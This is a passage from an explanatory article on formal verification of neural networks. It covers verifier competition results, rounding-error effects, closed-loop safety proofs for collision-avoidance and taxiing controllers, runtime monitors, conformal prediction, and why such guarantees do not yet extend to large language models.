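| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
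| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Classifiers trained for certification | not listed | CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet images | 6 minutes on average | 38 of 60 |

The tool had no trouble with VGG16, by far the largest network, but failed in 77 cases on transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The choice of problems partly explains this difference. Some of the VGG16 problems change only a single pixel, and the transformer benchmark excludes every problem that simple bounds can prove or a standard attack can refute. But transformers are also inherently harder to verify. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so the network isn't a linear function even when every neuron's mode is fixed.

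Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster over a decade. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the time limit, and α,β-CROWN solved many of them in about two seconds each. One of the three, Vibecheck, came second overall with 3,108 problems solved. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. If AI can write a leading verifier that quickly, the human labour of building one may soon matter much less than the computing time needed to run it.

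### When the tools go wrong

Verifiers usually fail because they run out of time or don't support some operation in the network. Wrong answers are rarer, but still common for software that issues proofs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, one for α,β-CROWN and none for Vibecheck. A newcomer, Agate, had 955, but largely because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples, so it is a poor example of a verifier issuing false proofs.

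These counts depend on how the organisers treat rounding. In 2025, every problem in one benchmark had a planted counterexample, so no proof could be right, but NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA 18. Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition in two ways. All 30 proofs kept their points when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly on the organisers' machine, but all 30 counted as wrong under a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance also raised the number of wrong results from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs and whose "proofs" are openly not guaranteed.

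A tolerance, however, can turn a property that holds into one that fails. For 2026 the organisers fixed the software version and ran every counterexample on an ordinary processor. A counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. If its output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted it keeps its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on the numerical details of this environment.

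Some claims remain impossible to judge. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. It may have been right, but the benchmark was built to exclude most problems that have counterexamples, so it is a poor test of whether a proof is valid. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

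The competition also doesn't require verifiers to account for rounding on the deployed machine. PyRAT's developers moved it from a machine without a GPU in 2025 to one with a GPU in 2026, although it doesn't round its bounds outwards on GPUs. The competition times are therefore for proofs about an ideal network with exact arithmetic. A proof that also accounts for rounding on the deployed machine would take at least as long with the same methods.

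### Certifying very large networks

Lipschitz-based certification avoids case splitting altogether, and *LipNeXt* (2026) extends it to image classifiers with a billion parameters. The method builds every layer so that it can't increase the distance between two inputs. The whole network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and nobody has to estimate it. The difference between two scores can then change at most √2 times as fast as the input, so the network is robust if

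margin > √2·ε

for every competing class. Apart from running the network, certification takes only a subtraction and a comparison per class, which is why it remains affordable at this size.

This check takes little computation, but it has restrictions. A developer has to train the network with these special layers from the start and can't certify an existing model this way. The certificate covers only small Euclidean changes to the input. For an image with 150,528 values that run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 spread evenly shifts each value by about two thirds of one brightness level out of 255. If the check fails, it can't be refined by splitting the problem into smaller cases, so the input gets no certificate.

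It also assumes exact arithmetic. Models of this size usually run in 16-bit formats, and Murray could certify nothing in those formats even on much smaller networks. For now, the certificate for a billion-parameter network therefore applies only to an idealized version that computes without rounding errors.

### Paying for more than one execution environment

A deployer could try to cover every possible order of additions one by one. The number of ways to add n numbers is

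1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 3)

because the third number can join the calculation in three places, the fourth in five, and so on. The 34,459,425 orders for ten numbers would take 34 seconds at a million a second. For twenty numbers there are 8.2 × 10²¹, and the time rises to 260 million years. A neuron often adds hundreds of products, and this count is for a single neuron and a single input.

Verifying only the environments that actually occur is more realistic. A service with three GPU models and batch sizes from 1 to 64 has at most 192 combinations, and probably far fewer distinct functions, since many batch sizes use the same kernels. The time needed to verify each function varies widely. For one of the classifiers in the table, α,β-CROWN reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 1,433 of 10,000 test images, which took 16.6 days of machine time for those images alone. Repeating this 192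 times would take 8.7 years on one machine, or 17 days on 192 machines. A large company could do that once, but would have to repeat it after any update that changed the kernels. It would also need a verifier that models each kernel's arithmetic, which α,β-CROWN doesn't.

If an error bound holds for every order of addition, one verification covers all these environments, as long as they use the same number format and follow the assumed rounding rules. This takes little computing time (Murray's certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input). The main drawback is that some inputs lose their certificates, especially on networks like Murray's CIFAR-10 classifier. Certificates remain valid after an update that only reorders the additions, but retraining requires new ones.

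Fixing the environment also allows a single verification, but it slows every run of the network. The slowdowns reported for language-model servers range from under 10% to well over 50%. Suppose a service keeps 100 GPUs busy and a fixed order slows it by 10%. That wastes the equivalent of ten GPUs, which within 40 hours adds up to more than the 16.6 days of machine time above. For a heavily used model, verifying several environments could therefore take less computation than enforcing one, if suitable verifiers existed. For a small controller, where a fixed order adds little computation, fixing the environment is clearly the better choice.

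### Test images, live inputs and whole input spaces

Certifying a test set is a one-off cost, and the result is a statistic. The organisers' benchmark of classifiers trained for certification started from 60,000 robustness questions about six networks. α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of them open after 1,000 seconds each, which is almost 35 days of machine time spent without an answer. The open questions also make the networks hard to compare. Two of them classify CIFAR-10 images and have a radius of 2/255:

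| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified | Unanswered | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.0–72.6% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.3–74.6% |

The wider network has fewer certificates but could still be more robust. Training for a larger radius, 8/255, reduced the unanswered share to about 1.3%, but ordinary accuracy fell to about 57%. Training can therefore make a network easier to verify, but less accurate.

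These certificates guarantee nothing about the next image from a camera, because that image will almost never lie within 2/255 of a test image. If future images resemble the test set, a similar share of them should be certifiable, but nobody knows which ones.

To guarantee anything about a live input, the system has to certify it when it arrives. If the input is certified, an attacker who moved a clean image by at most ε can't have changed the answer, because the clean image lies within ε of the one received. But the best of these classifiers has certificates for only two thirds of its test images, so the system needs a safe fallback for at least a quarter of its inputs, however long the verifier runs.

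Live certification has strict time limits. At 16 milliseconds per image, one laptop processor could certify a day's million images in under four and a half hours. If 5% of the images instead took 1,000 seconds each, the service would need almost 580 machines for those images alone, and the answers would arrive far too late for a vehicle to act on them.

Proving a property over the whole input space gives the strongest guarantee and adds no computation at run time, because the proof already covers every input the network can receive. Robustness can't be such a property, because any classifier that gives more than one answer has a boundary between answers, and inputs close to that boundary are never robust. A suitable property might be that a controller always keeps its system within a safe set of states. The controller certificates in the 2026 competition are of this type. Each network includes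 a model of the system's dynamics, and the proof covers every state within fixed limits.

Proofs that divide the input space into boxes and check each one work for networks with few inputs. Dividing each of ACAS Xu's five inputs into 20 intervals gives 3.2 million boxes, which a verifier can handle, especially since good bounds let it use larger boxes. Dividing each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image into just two intervals gives more than 10²³⁵ boxes.

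The table below shows how much computation each type of guarantee has required so far. The times come from different machines, and those marked as limits are the longest a tool was allowed to run, so they indicate only the scale.

| What the proof covers | Rounding on the deployed machine | Network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to one image (*LipNeXt*) | not covered | a billion parameters | about one run of the network |
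| Changes to one image, by branch and bound (Ladner and colleagues) | not covered | 138 million parameters | up to 20 minutes |
| Small changes to one live input (Murray) | covered in 32 bits, for any order of additions | classifiers with up to 3,072 inputs | 2–16 milliseconds, after up to 3 minutes of preparation |
| Large regions of a five-input space (Ladner and colleagues) | not covered | 13,000 parameters | up to 116 seconds |
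| All states within fixed limits (Ladner and colleagues) | not covered | 1,000–4,000 parameters, 2–6 inputs | under 2 minutes |
| The exact C program (Manino and colleagues) | covered, if the compiler keeps the order | up to 170,000 parameters attempted, unreliable beyond one layer | up to 15 minutes |

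## Does the proof survive changes in the physical surroundings?

Even a proof that allows for every rounding error covers only the specified inputs and property. If a camera slips in its mount, or an aircraft meets wind that the engineers left out of their model, the proof is still correct, but it no longer describes the system's situation. Its value in deployment therefore depends on how much of the surroundings the engineers described mathematically.

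### Which changes fit into an input set?

The usual input set is a small ball around one image, and ordinary changes in weather or light quickly move the image outside it. Suppose evening light darkens every pixel of a 28 × 28 image by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Euclidean length of that change is 0.2 × √784 = 5.6, almost 19 times the radius of 0.3 at which Murray certified MNIST digits. Enlarging the ball to include this change would not help, because no good classifier could be robust to every change in the larger ball. A change of length 5.6 can also turn 31 pixels from black to white, which is enough to make a 3 into an 8.

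A verifier can handle the darker image if the input set contains only changes in brightness. The altured image is x* + b·1, where x* is the original, 1 is an image of ones and b lies between −0.2 and 0.2. This formula is a linear layer, so the engineer can put it in front of the network and verify over the single number b instead of 784 pixels. Two more ReLUs, arranged as 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(v)), keep each pixel value v between 0 and 1.

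Blur works the same way. If the matrix K applies the full blur, then (1 − t)x* + tKx* is linear in t and runs from the sharp image at t = 0 to the fully blurred one at t = 1. Rotation is harder because each pixel of the rotated image is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original, whose weights depend on the sine and cosine of the angle. The verifier can divide the range of angles into narrow slices and compute limits for every pixel in each slice.

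These formulas only alter the pixels of an existing photograph, so they cannot reproduce many real changes. A tilted camera shows scenery that was outside the original frame, and the effects of rain and glare depend on the lens, the light and everything in view. For such cases, researchers use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark that joins a generative model to an MNIST classifier. The input set is a ball in the generative model's input space, so the proof covers whatever variations the model learned to produce within that ball.

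A new kind of obstacle is the hardest change to cover, because the modeller has to think of it before the proof can include it. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues verify drone missions that involve no neural network against every arrangement of obstacles and no-fly zones within stated limits. Their solver either finds an arrangement in which the mission fails or proves that none exists. Such a proof establishes far more than a set of test flights can, but it does not cover anything outside the limits.

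### What the ACAS Xu proofs cover

A true statement about a network's output may imply little about safety, as the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks show. Katz and colleagues proved, for a narrow set of inputs, that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder approaches from straight ahead. In this set, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead, the ownship (the aircraft carrying the system) flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 960 feet per second or more.

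At those speeds the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. The strongest advisory turns the ownship by 3 degrees per second, which moves it sideways by only about 22 feet in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, coming within 500 feet of each other counts as a near mid-air collision, so the advice that Katz and colleagues proved correct comes too late to prevent one. Whether the aircraft get into that position depends on the advisories of the previous minute, which the property does not cover.

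Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, used closed-loop analysis to examine whole encounters, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's position and therefore the network's next inputs. They made generous assumptions under which the system should at least be safe: the sensors are perfect, the intruder flies straight at constant speed, and the aircraft receiving advisories follows each one exactly and immediately.

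Bak and Tran's method works backwards from near collisions. It first changes the system slightly by rounding the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network reads them. It then divides all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 groups and computes which states one second earlier could have led to each group. To check whether the network would have given the necessary advisory, the method runs it on each rounded state. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete route to a near collision. Bak and Tran replayed such routes on the original system without the rounding, and usually had a confirmed failure in under a minute.

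In one encounter, the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network advises a right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range and keeps advising right turns for 56 seconds, but the aircraft still pass within 309 feet of each other. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range so that it can turn earlier, but the positions in their trace point to the direction of the turn as the fault. A steady weak left turn, begun at the same moment, would have kept the ownship about 2,700 feet from the intruder's path.

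Another encounter is more worrying, because the system causes the near collision. A fast intruder approaches from behind, but the ownship is already clear of its path. If the ownship flew straight on, the intruder would pass more than 4,000 feet away. But the network advises a long right turn that takes the ownship back across the intruder's path, and the aircraft come within 254 feet of each other.

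These failures do not contradict the earlier proofs. In both encounters, the ownship flies too slowly for the head-on property to apply. Even with a wider speed range, that property would not rule out the first failure, because the network does advise a turn, whereas a closed-loop property has to specify where the aircraft end up.

Bak and Tran also proved in 32 minutes that the system with rounded inputs has no near collisions in part of the operating range, where the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Since their method only runs the network, it avoids the usual gap between ideal and deployed arithmetic, provided that the aircraft's computer gives the same advisories as the one used for the proof. But the proof checks the separation only once a second. At the highest closing speed, 2,400 feet per second, two aircraft cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so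 the proof could miss a near collision between checks. At ownship speeds just below 1,000 feet per second, even the original system has a counterexample.

Random testing would rarely have found these cases. About one in 88,000 simulated encounters at equal altitude ended in a near collision, compared with about one in 21 million when the aircraft started at different altitudes. In the simulated equal-altitude failures, the ownship never flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a failure at 882 feet per second.

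*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) gives closed-loop proofs, for horizontal and for vertical advisories, that networks inspired by ACAS X are safe as long as the aircraft's motion stays within fixed limits. Looser limits led to potentially unsafe encounters. According to Bak and Tran, the horizontal proof assumed one fixed speed for each aircraft and took 227 hours of processor time.

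### How errors grow from step to step

Most closed-loop verifiers work forwards. They describe the physical system, called the plant, by a differential equation:

ẋ = f(x, u)

Here x is the state (such as position and speed), ẋ is its rate of change, u is the controller's output and f describes the physics. The network reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant in between. Starting from a set of initial states, the verifier computes a set that contains every state the system could reach one interval later, then repeats the calculation from that set. The system is safe for the period covered if none of these sets contains an unsafe state.

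Each set is slightly too large, and the next step starts from it, so the excess can grow quickly. Take a controller that moves a quantity x halfway back to zero at each step:

next x = x + 0.5u,  with u = −x

If x starts between −1 and 1, its true range halves at every step and is about ±0.001 after ten steps. If the verifier computes the ranges of x and u separately, both are ±1, and it bounds the next x by ±1.5. The computed range then grows by half at every step and reaches ±58 after ten. The controller is stable, but this calculation ignores the fact that u is negative whenever x is positive. Better tools track this relationship through both the network and the plant.

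Dividing the state space into cells causes a second kind of growth. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) studied a car that must brake before hitting a stationary vehicle. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres wide. A car moving at 0.3 metres per second covers 1.5 centimetres between control decisions. But after each step the analysis includes all of every cell the car might have entered, so the car appears able to advance a whole cell per step and cross all 60 metres in 100 steps, or five seconds.

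As a result, the method could not prove any state safe, even one with a nearly stationary car far from the obstacle. Cai and colleagues then joined three control steps into one large network and returned to cells only after the third step. This proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided. Simulations had already found failures in 3,463. When the controller acted five times a second instead of twenty, it braked slightly worse, but only 3.5% of the cells stayed undecided.

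*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) avoids long chains of reachable sets. It starts from a set of manoeuvres that earlier work had proved safe and checks whether the network ever leaves it. The paper reports proofs for two networks that give vertical collision-avoidance advice, each taking about 20 minutes. It also reports an unsafe reversal in another network, which told an aircraft to descend just after telling it to climb.

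### What closed-loop tools can prove today

An annual friendly competition measures progress on such problems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks with 2 to 12 state variables. The table shows a selection:

| System | State variables | Period covered | Result | Computing time |
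|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | four tools proved it safe | 0.1–3.2 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | three tools proved the property | 0.6–4.1 s |
| Simple car model | 4 | 10 s | three tools proved it reaches its goal | 7–11 s |
| Robot, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | two tools proved the property | 2.2 and 6.9 min |
| Robot, trained for robustness | 4 | 6 s | four tools proved the property | 2.3–33 s |
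| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 5 s | two tools proved the property | 33 s and 58 min |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 2 s | three tools found a violation | 1.9–6.8 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | one tool, from a smaller starting set | 3.8 min |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | no tool settled the full problem | – |

A system with few state variables can still be hard to verify. The docking problem has only four, but its speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear condition. Training matters more here. CORA took 412 seconds on the robot's ordinary controller and about two seconds on the one trained for robustness.

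These are small problems. No controller has more than a thousand neurons, and many starting sets are tiny. The simple car starts within a square 0.05 units on each side and has to reach a goal about ten units away. JuliaReach could not verify the drone from the full starting set, but succeeded when each range was a hundred times narrower.

Small differences in the model of the surroundings can reverse the verification result. In one benchmark on vertical collision avoidance, the pilot may choose among several accelerations that comply with an advisory. With the aircraft's initial climb rate set to −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe for a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration. With the same network and starting positions, both found a near collision for a pilot who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. Assumptions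 about the controller's timing can also change the result. Three other tools proved a property of the single pendulum for a controller that updates at fixed intervals, but the pendulum violates that property under immrax's assumption that the network updates its output continuously.

### Adding wind, sensor noise and model error

A verifier can include disturbances if someone states how large they may be. Wind, or an error in the physical model, adds a term w to the equation, and sensor noise adds an error e to the state that the network N reads:

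ẋ = f(x, u) + w,  u = N(x + e)

The proof then has to hold for every w and e within fixed limits. In the earlier example, suppose wind can push x by up to 0.1 at each step. The range then settles at ±0.2 instead of shrinking to zero, because at that size the controller removes exactly as much as the wind adds. With no wind and a sensor error of up to 0.1, the range would settle at ±0.1. If the controller did not pull x back, the pushes would add up without limit.

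Among the 12 competition benchmarks, only the simple car includes a disturbance term, an error of at most 0.0001 in its acceleration. JuliaReach treats the error as an unknown constant, so its proof covers a steady push but not one that changes direction during the ten seconds. Real gusts change, so an engineer who reads "verified with disturbances" needs to know which kind the proof covers.

Sensor error can make a good controller dangerous. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) examines a controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. With its original settings, the controller is unsafe under the worst perception errors the analysis allows, while other settings remain safe. If the controller reacts too strongly to sideways position, a misreading makes it overcorrect and steer the aircraft off the runway.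 If it relies too heavily on heading, the aircraft can drift off course while the readings show it as aligned.

### When the sensor is a camera

A radar reading is a distance plus a bounded error, but no exact equation gives the image a camera will record from a known position. The same position produces different images in sun and rain, or after another aircraft has left skid marks on the runway. To verify the whole control loop, researchers have to replace the camera with a model of it.

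Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this for the taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. (Sydney Katz led this study, and Guy Katz led *Reluplex*.) They trained a generative model on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each reduced to 8 × 16 grey pixels. The model takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, and draws the view from the wing. Its output feeds into the controller, so the combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts from almost any position with a small heading error. It settles near the centre within 16 seconds if its initial heading is within 10 degrees of straight.

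The proof covers every image the generative model can produce, but it applies to real images only if they are among them. To test this, the researchers measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the model could produce. The distances were much larger for one version that had learned to produce only the gaps between the centreline dashes, so the test can expose a poor model. But the test images came from the same simulator and the same 200-metre stretch of runway as the training images, so the test gives no evidence about another runway or a wet one. The researchers also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers because extreme values produced visibly flawed images. This was sensible, but it made the proof depend on a judgement about which images are realistic.

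The combined network has since become a standard test. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that tests whether the network's output stays close to a set of simple linear models, which would be easier to use in closed-loop analysis. Cai and colleagues computed reachable sets for the same aircraft more precisely, shrinking the computed region where it settles from 661 cells with the old method to 240. They state that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world, and a more precise calculation does not account for conditions the camera model leaves out, such as rain.

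A camera model whose inputs have physical meaning at least makes clear which conditions a proof covers. The extra inputs in earlier models had none. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) trains a model whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as the lighting, each with a stated range. The proof covers every combination within those ranges, even if the conditions change from one step to the next. For the braking car with grey images, the method proved or refuted safety for every cell, whereas the previous best method left 38% undecided. With colour images, which nobody had verified before, it decided over 80% of cells. The training images are still simulated, and the guarantee depends on how closely the model matches a real camera.

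Another way to model a camera is to measure how often the network misreads its images. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) tested TaxiNet, a network that Boeing developed to estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway, on 11,108 images. They sorted headings into three classes, numbered 0 to 2. When the true class was 2, the network output 0 in 37.7% of cases. They replaced the camera and the network with a random process that makes errors at the measured rates, then used a probabilistic verifier to calculate the chance that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway. This works for a network of any size because the calculation doesn't use the network's internals.

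The result is a probability, and it rests on the assumption that future images come from the same distribution as the test images. The researchers can calculate how much uncertainty comes from having only 11,108 images, but that calculation depends on the same assumption. A change in lighting alone can make the assumption false. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) compares TaxiNet's errors on bright and dark images. For an aircraft in class 0 for both position and heading, the network was right on 964 bright images and reported heading class 1 on 44. It was right on 499 dark images and made the same error on 621.

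The random process also draws a new error at each step, while real errors tend to persist. If each reading independently mistakes class 2 for class 0 with probability 37.7%, the probability of five mistakes in a row is 0.8%. But if low sun causes the mistake, the sun will still be low a second later, and the probability of five in a row could be almost as high as that of one. Both cases can have the same average error rate, but the second is far more dangerous for an aircraft that is slowly drifting.

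### Detecting that the assumptions have failed

A system can also watch for conditions outside its proof and switch to something safer. Assumptions about physical motion are simple to check. After each step, the monitor compares the measured state with the state the plant equation predicted. If the difference exceeds what the limits on w and e allow, the proof no longer applies. The same check can detect when an intruder assumed to fly straight has started to turn.

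Images are harder to check, because no equation separates normal images from abnormal ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules from TaxiNet that tend to hold when its answer is correct, and used them as a guard. If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and after a fixed number of rejections it stops or enters a safe mode. The guard accepted 82.1% of the test images. If rejections were independent, three in a row would happen about 0.6% of the time, so false alarms would be manageable. But the guard is an imperfect classifier, and in unfamiliar conditions it may accept an image that the network misreads.

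Detection helps only if a safe action is still possible. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 40 metres to stop, or 60 if the monitor takes one second to raise the alarm. The main controller must therefore keep the car at least 60 metres from any obstacle at that speed, which is a closed-loop property that a verifier can check in advance. The backup controller also needs its own proof and must not depend on the sensor that has just failed. An aircraft can brake to a halt on a taxiway but not in flight, where there may be no simple controller that is safe in every encounter.

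A monitor with a verified backup therefore weakens the assumption that conditions stay within the model. It requires only that any dangerous departure show up in the measurements while the backup can still act. That assumption is often reasonable for wind or a failing motor, though much less certain for a camera that gives a plausible but wrong view of the road.

### Statistical guarantees

Conformal prediction accepts that the network makes errors and measures how much allowance to make for them. Instead of a single answer, it returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99%.

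1. Collect images with known positions that played no part in training, say 999 of them.
2. For each image, compute a score: 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true position.
3. Sort the scores and take the 990th smallest as the threshold.
4. In use, return every position whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the new image and the 999 earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 images is equally likely, the new image's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. It is therefore among the lowest 990 with a probability of at least 99%. The argument doesn't depend on knowing the network's weights or on the network being accurate, though a poor network returns larger sets.

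*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies this to taxiing, using a small wheeled robot in a simulator in place of the aircraft. The network assigns probabilities to 15 combinations of position and heading, and simulated images provide the calibration data. A safety shield can then block any action that would be dangerous in at least one state in the returned set, so the system acts cautiously when the image is ambiguous.

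The 99% is an average over all images, so the rate can be lower for some kinds of image. If 5% of images contain glare, the set could include the true position for 80% of those and 100% of the rest, and reach 99% overall. The guarantee also applies to one image at a time. Over 100 images, a 1% error rate allows one error on average. To keep the chance of any error in 100 images at or below 1%, without assuming that the errors are independent, the rate per image has to fall to 0.01%. That requires at least 9,999 calibration images, and probably much larger sets of possible positions.

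Exchangeability fails when the surroundings change, so calibration on bright images gives no guarantee for dark ones. TaxiNet's errors show how large the difference can be. Engineers can calibrate separately for each kind of weather, but they need enough images of each kind and a reliable way to tell which one applies. They cannot calibrate for a condition that nobody has photographed, so the system has to rely on a monitor to detect the change in time.

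## Could such guarantees cover large language models?

No current method can prove that a large language model is harmless. Faster computers alone would not change this, because nobody has defined "harmless" precisely enough for a verifier to check. Researchers have proved properties of tiny language models, and testers can estimate how often a large one misbehaves on a given range of prompts. Engineers can also prove that the software around a model limits what its outputs can do, and AI has recently made proofs about software much easier to produce.

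### Why language models are harder to verify

Size is the most obvious obstacle. Even the best verifier in the 2026 competition had trouble with vision transformers of at most 76,000 parameters. A language model with 4 billion parameters, small by today's standards, is over 50,000 times larger. The billion-parameter image classifiers that have certificates rely on special layers that standard language models lack.

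Attention also makes bounds looser. For each token, an attention layer computes a score sᵢ for every token it draws on, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The output is the average of the tokens' values, using these weights. Suppose there are two tokens, both with the value 10, and each score can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The output is always 10, because the weights add up to 1. But each weight can lie between 0.12 and 0.88, so a verifier that bounds the weights separately can prove only that the output is between 2.4 and 17.6. Better methods take the sum of the weights into account. In a real model, however, the values also depend on the input, and each layer starts from the loose bounds of the one before.

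Text has no natural counterpart to the ball around an image. Changing every pixel by 1/255 leaves a picture looking the same, but words do not change by small amounts. A verifier could use a ball around the vector that represents a token inside the model, but most points in that ball correspond to no text, and a paraphrase of the whole request may lie far outside it. Engineers can instead list acceptable substitutes for each word, but five options for each of 20 words give 95 trillion versions of one sentence.

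A language model also forms a closed loop with its own output, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. It usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so a proof about complete answers has to cover every sequence of choices or bound the probability of a bad answer. Always taking the most probable token removes this randomness, although rounding differences between machines can still change the text. If the model can browse the web or run commands, its inputs may include pages that an attacker wrote, and the effects of its actions depend on files, servers and people.

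Even a verifier that handled all of this would need a property to prove. For collision avoidance, engineers can require that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other. Harmlessness has no comparable formula, because the same text can be safe or dangerous depending on who reads it. A nurse needs to know the largest safe dose of a medicine, but the same figure could help someone plan an overdose. People can also split a harmful project into questions that each look innocent. A developer could train a second network to score outputs for harm and try to prove that the score stays low, but the specification would then include the scorer's mistakes.

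### What researchers have proved about transformers

For a small enough model and a precise task, a proof can cover every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one attention layer and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

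Since there are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, the researchers could run a model on all of them and get its exact accuracy. To find shorter proofs, they used mechanistic interpretability, working out what algorithm the network's weights carry out. They found that the attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to that attention, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

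This explanation lets a proof skip most of the inputs. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and attention computes an average. It is therefore enough to check sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other, while assuming the worst about their order. Using more of the explanation shortens the proof further but weakens the result:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
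|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences of at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify another part of the model, with a crude error bound | 2 million | 0.0003% |

Random guessing would be right 1.6% of the time, so the last guarantee is worthless.

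The guarantees weaken because the explanation leaves out small parts of the weights, and a proof has to assume that these have the worst possible effect. In the attention scores, the main component is about 620 times as strong as the next, so the omitted parts rarely matter in practice, but their worst-case effects add up in a proof. Suppose 32 omitted terms can each shift a score by 0.1 in either direction. If their signs were random, the total shift would typically be about 0.6, but a proof has to allow for 3.2. Gross and colleagues identify this growth of unexplained errors as a key challenge. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to judge explanations of a network, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound.

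Computation may not be the main obstacle to using the method on large models. The number of operations in the 95.3% proof grows in proportion to v³k², where v is the vocabulary size and k is the input length. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an input of 1,000 would require about 10²¹ operations, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model. But the formula applies to one attention layer and a task where order is irrelevant. A large model has dozens of layers, nobody has a complete explanation of any of them, and the unexplained errors would grow from layer to layer.

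The property is also much weaker than safety. It concerns average accuracy over all inputs, and 99.92% accuracy still allows about 13,000 wrong answers. If a single answer can cause serious harm, a model could have an unacceptable worst case despite excellent average accuracy.

### Bounding the rate of bad outputs

Testers can make a statistical claim about a model of any size. They choose a distribution of prompts, draw n of them independently and grade the answers. If the true rate of bad answers is p, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p with 95% confidence:

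p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If all 3,000 answers in a test are acceptable, the test supports a rate of bad answers below one in 1,000. Supporting a limit of one in a million takes three million acceptable answers. A test with a few bad answers still gives a limit, but a higher one. For example, three bad answers out of 10,000 give an upper limit of about 7.8 in 10,000.

The formula for a statistical certificate does not depend on the number of parameters. It also needs no allowance for rounding, because the test runs the deployed network itself, whereas most proofs are about an ideal network that can differ from the deployed one. The test should still use the same hardware, software and range of batch sizes as the deployed system.

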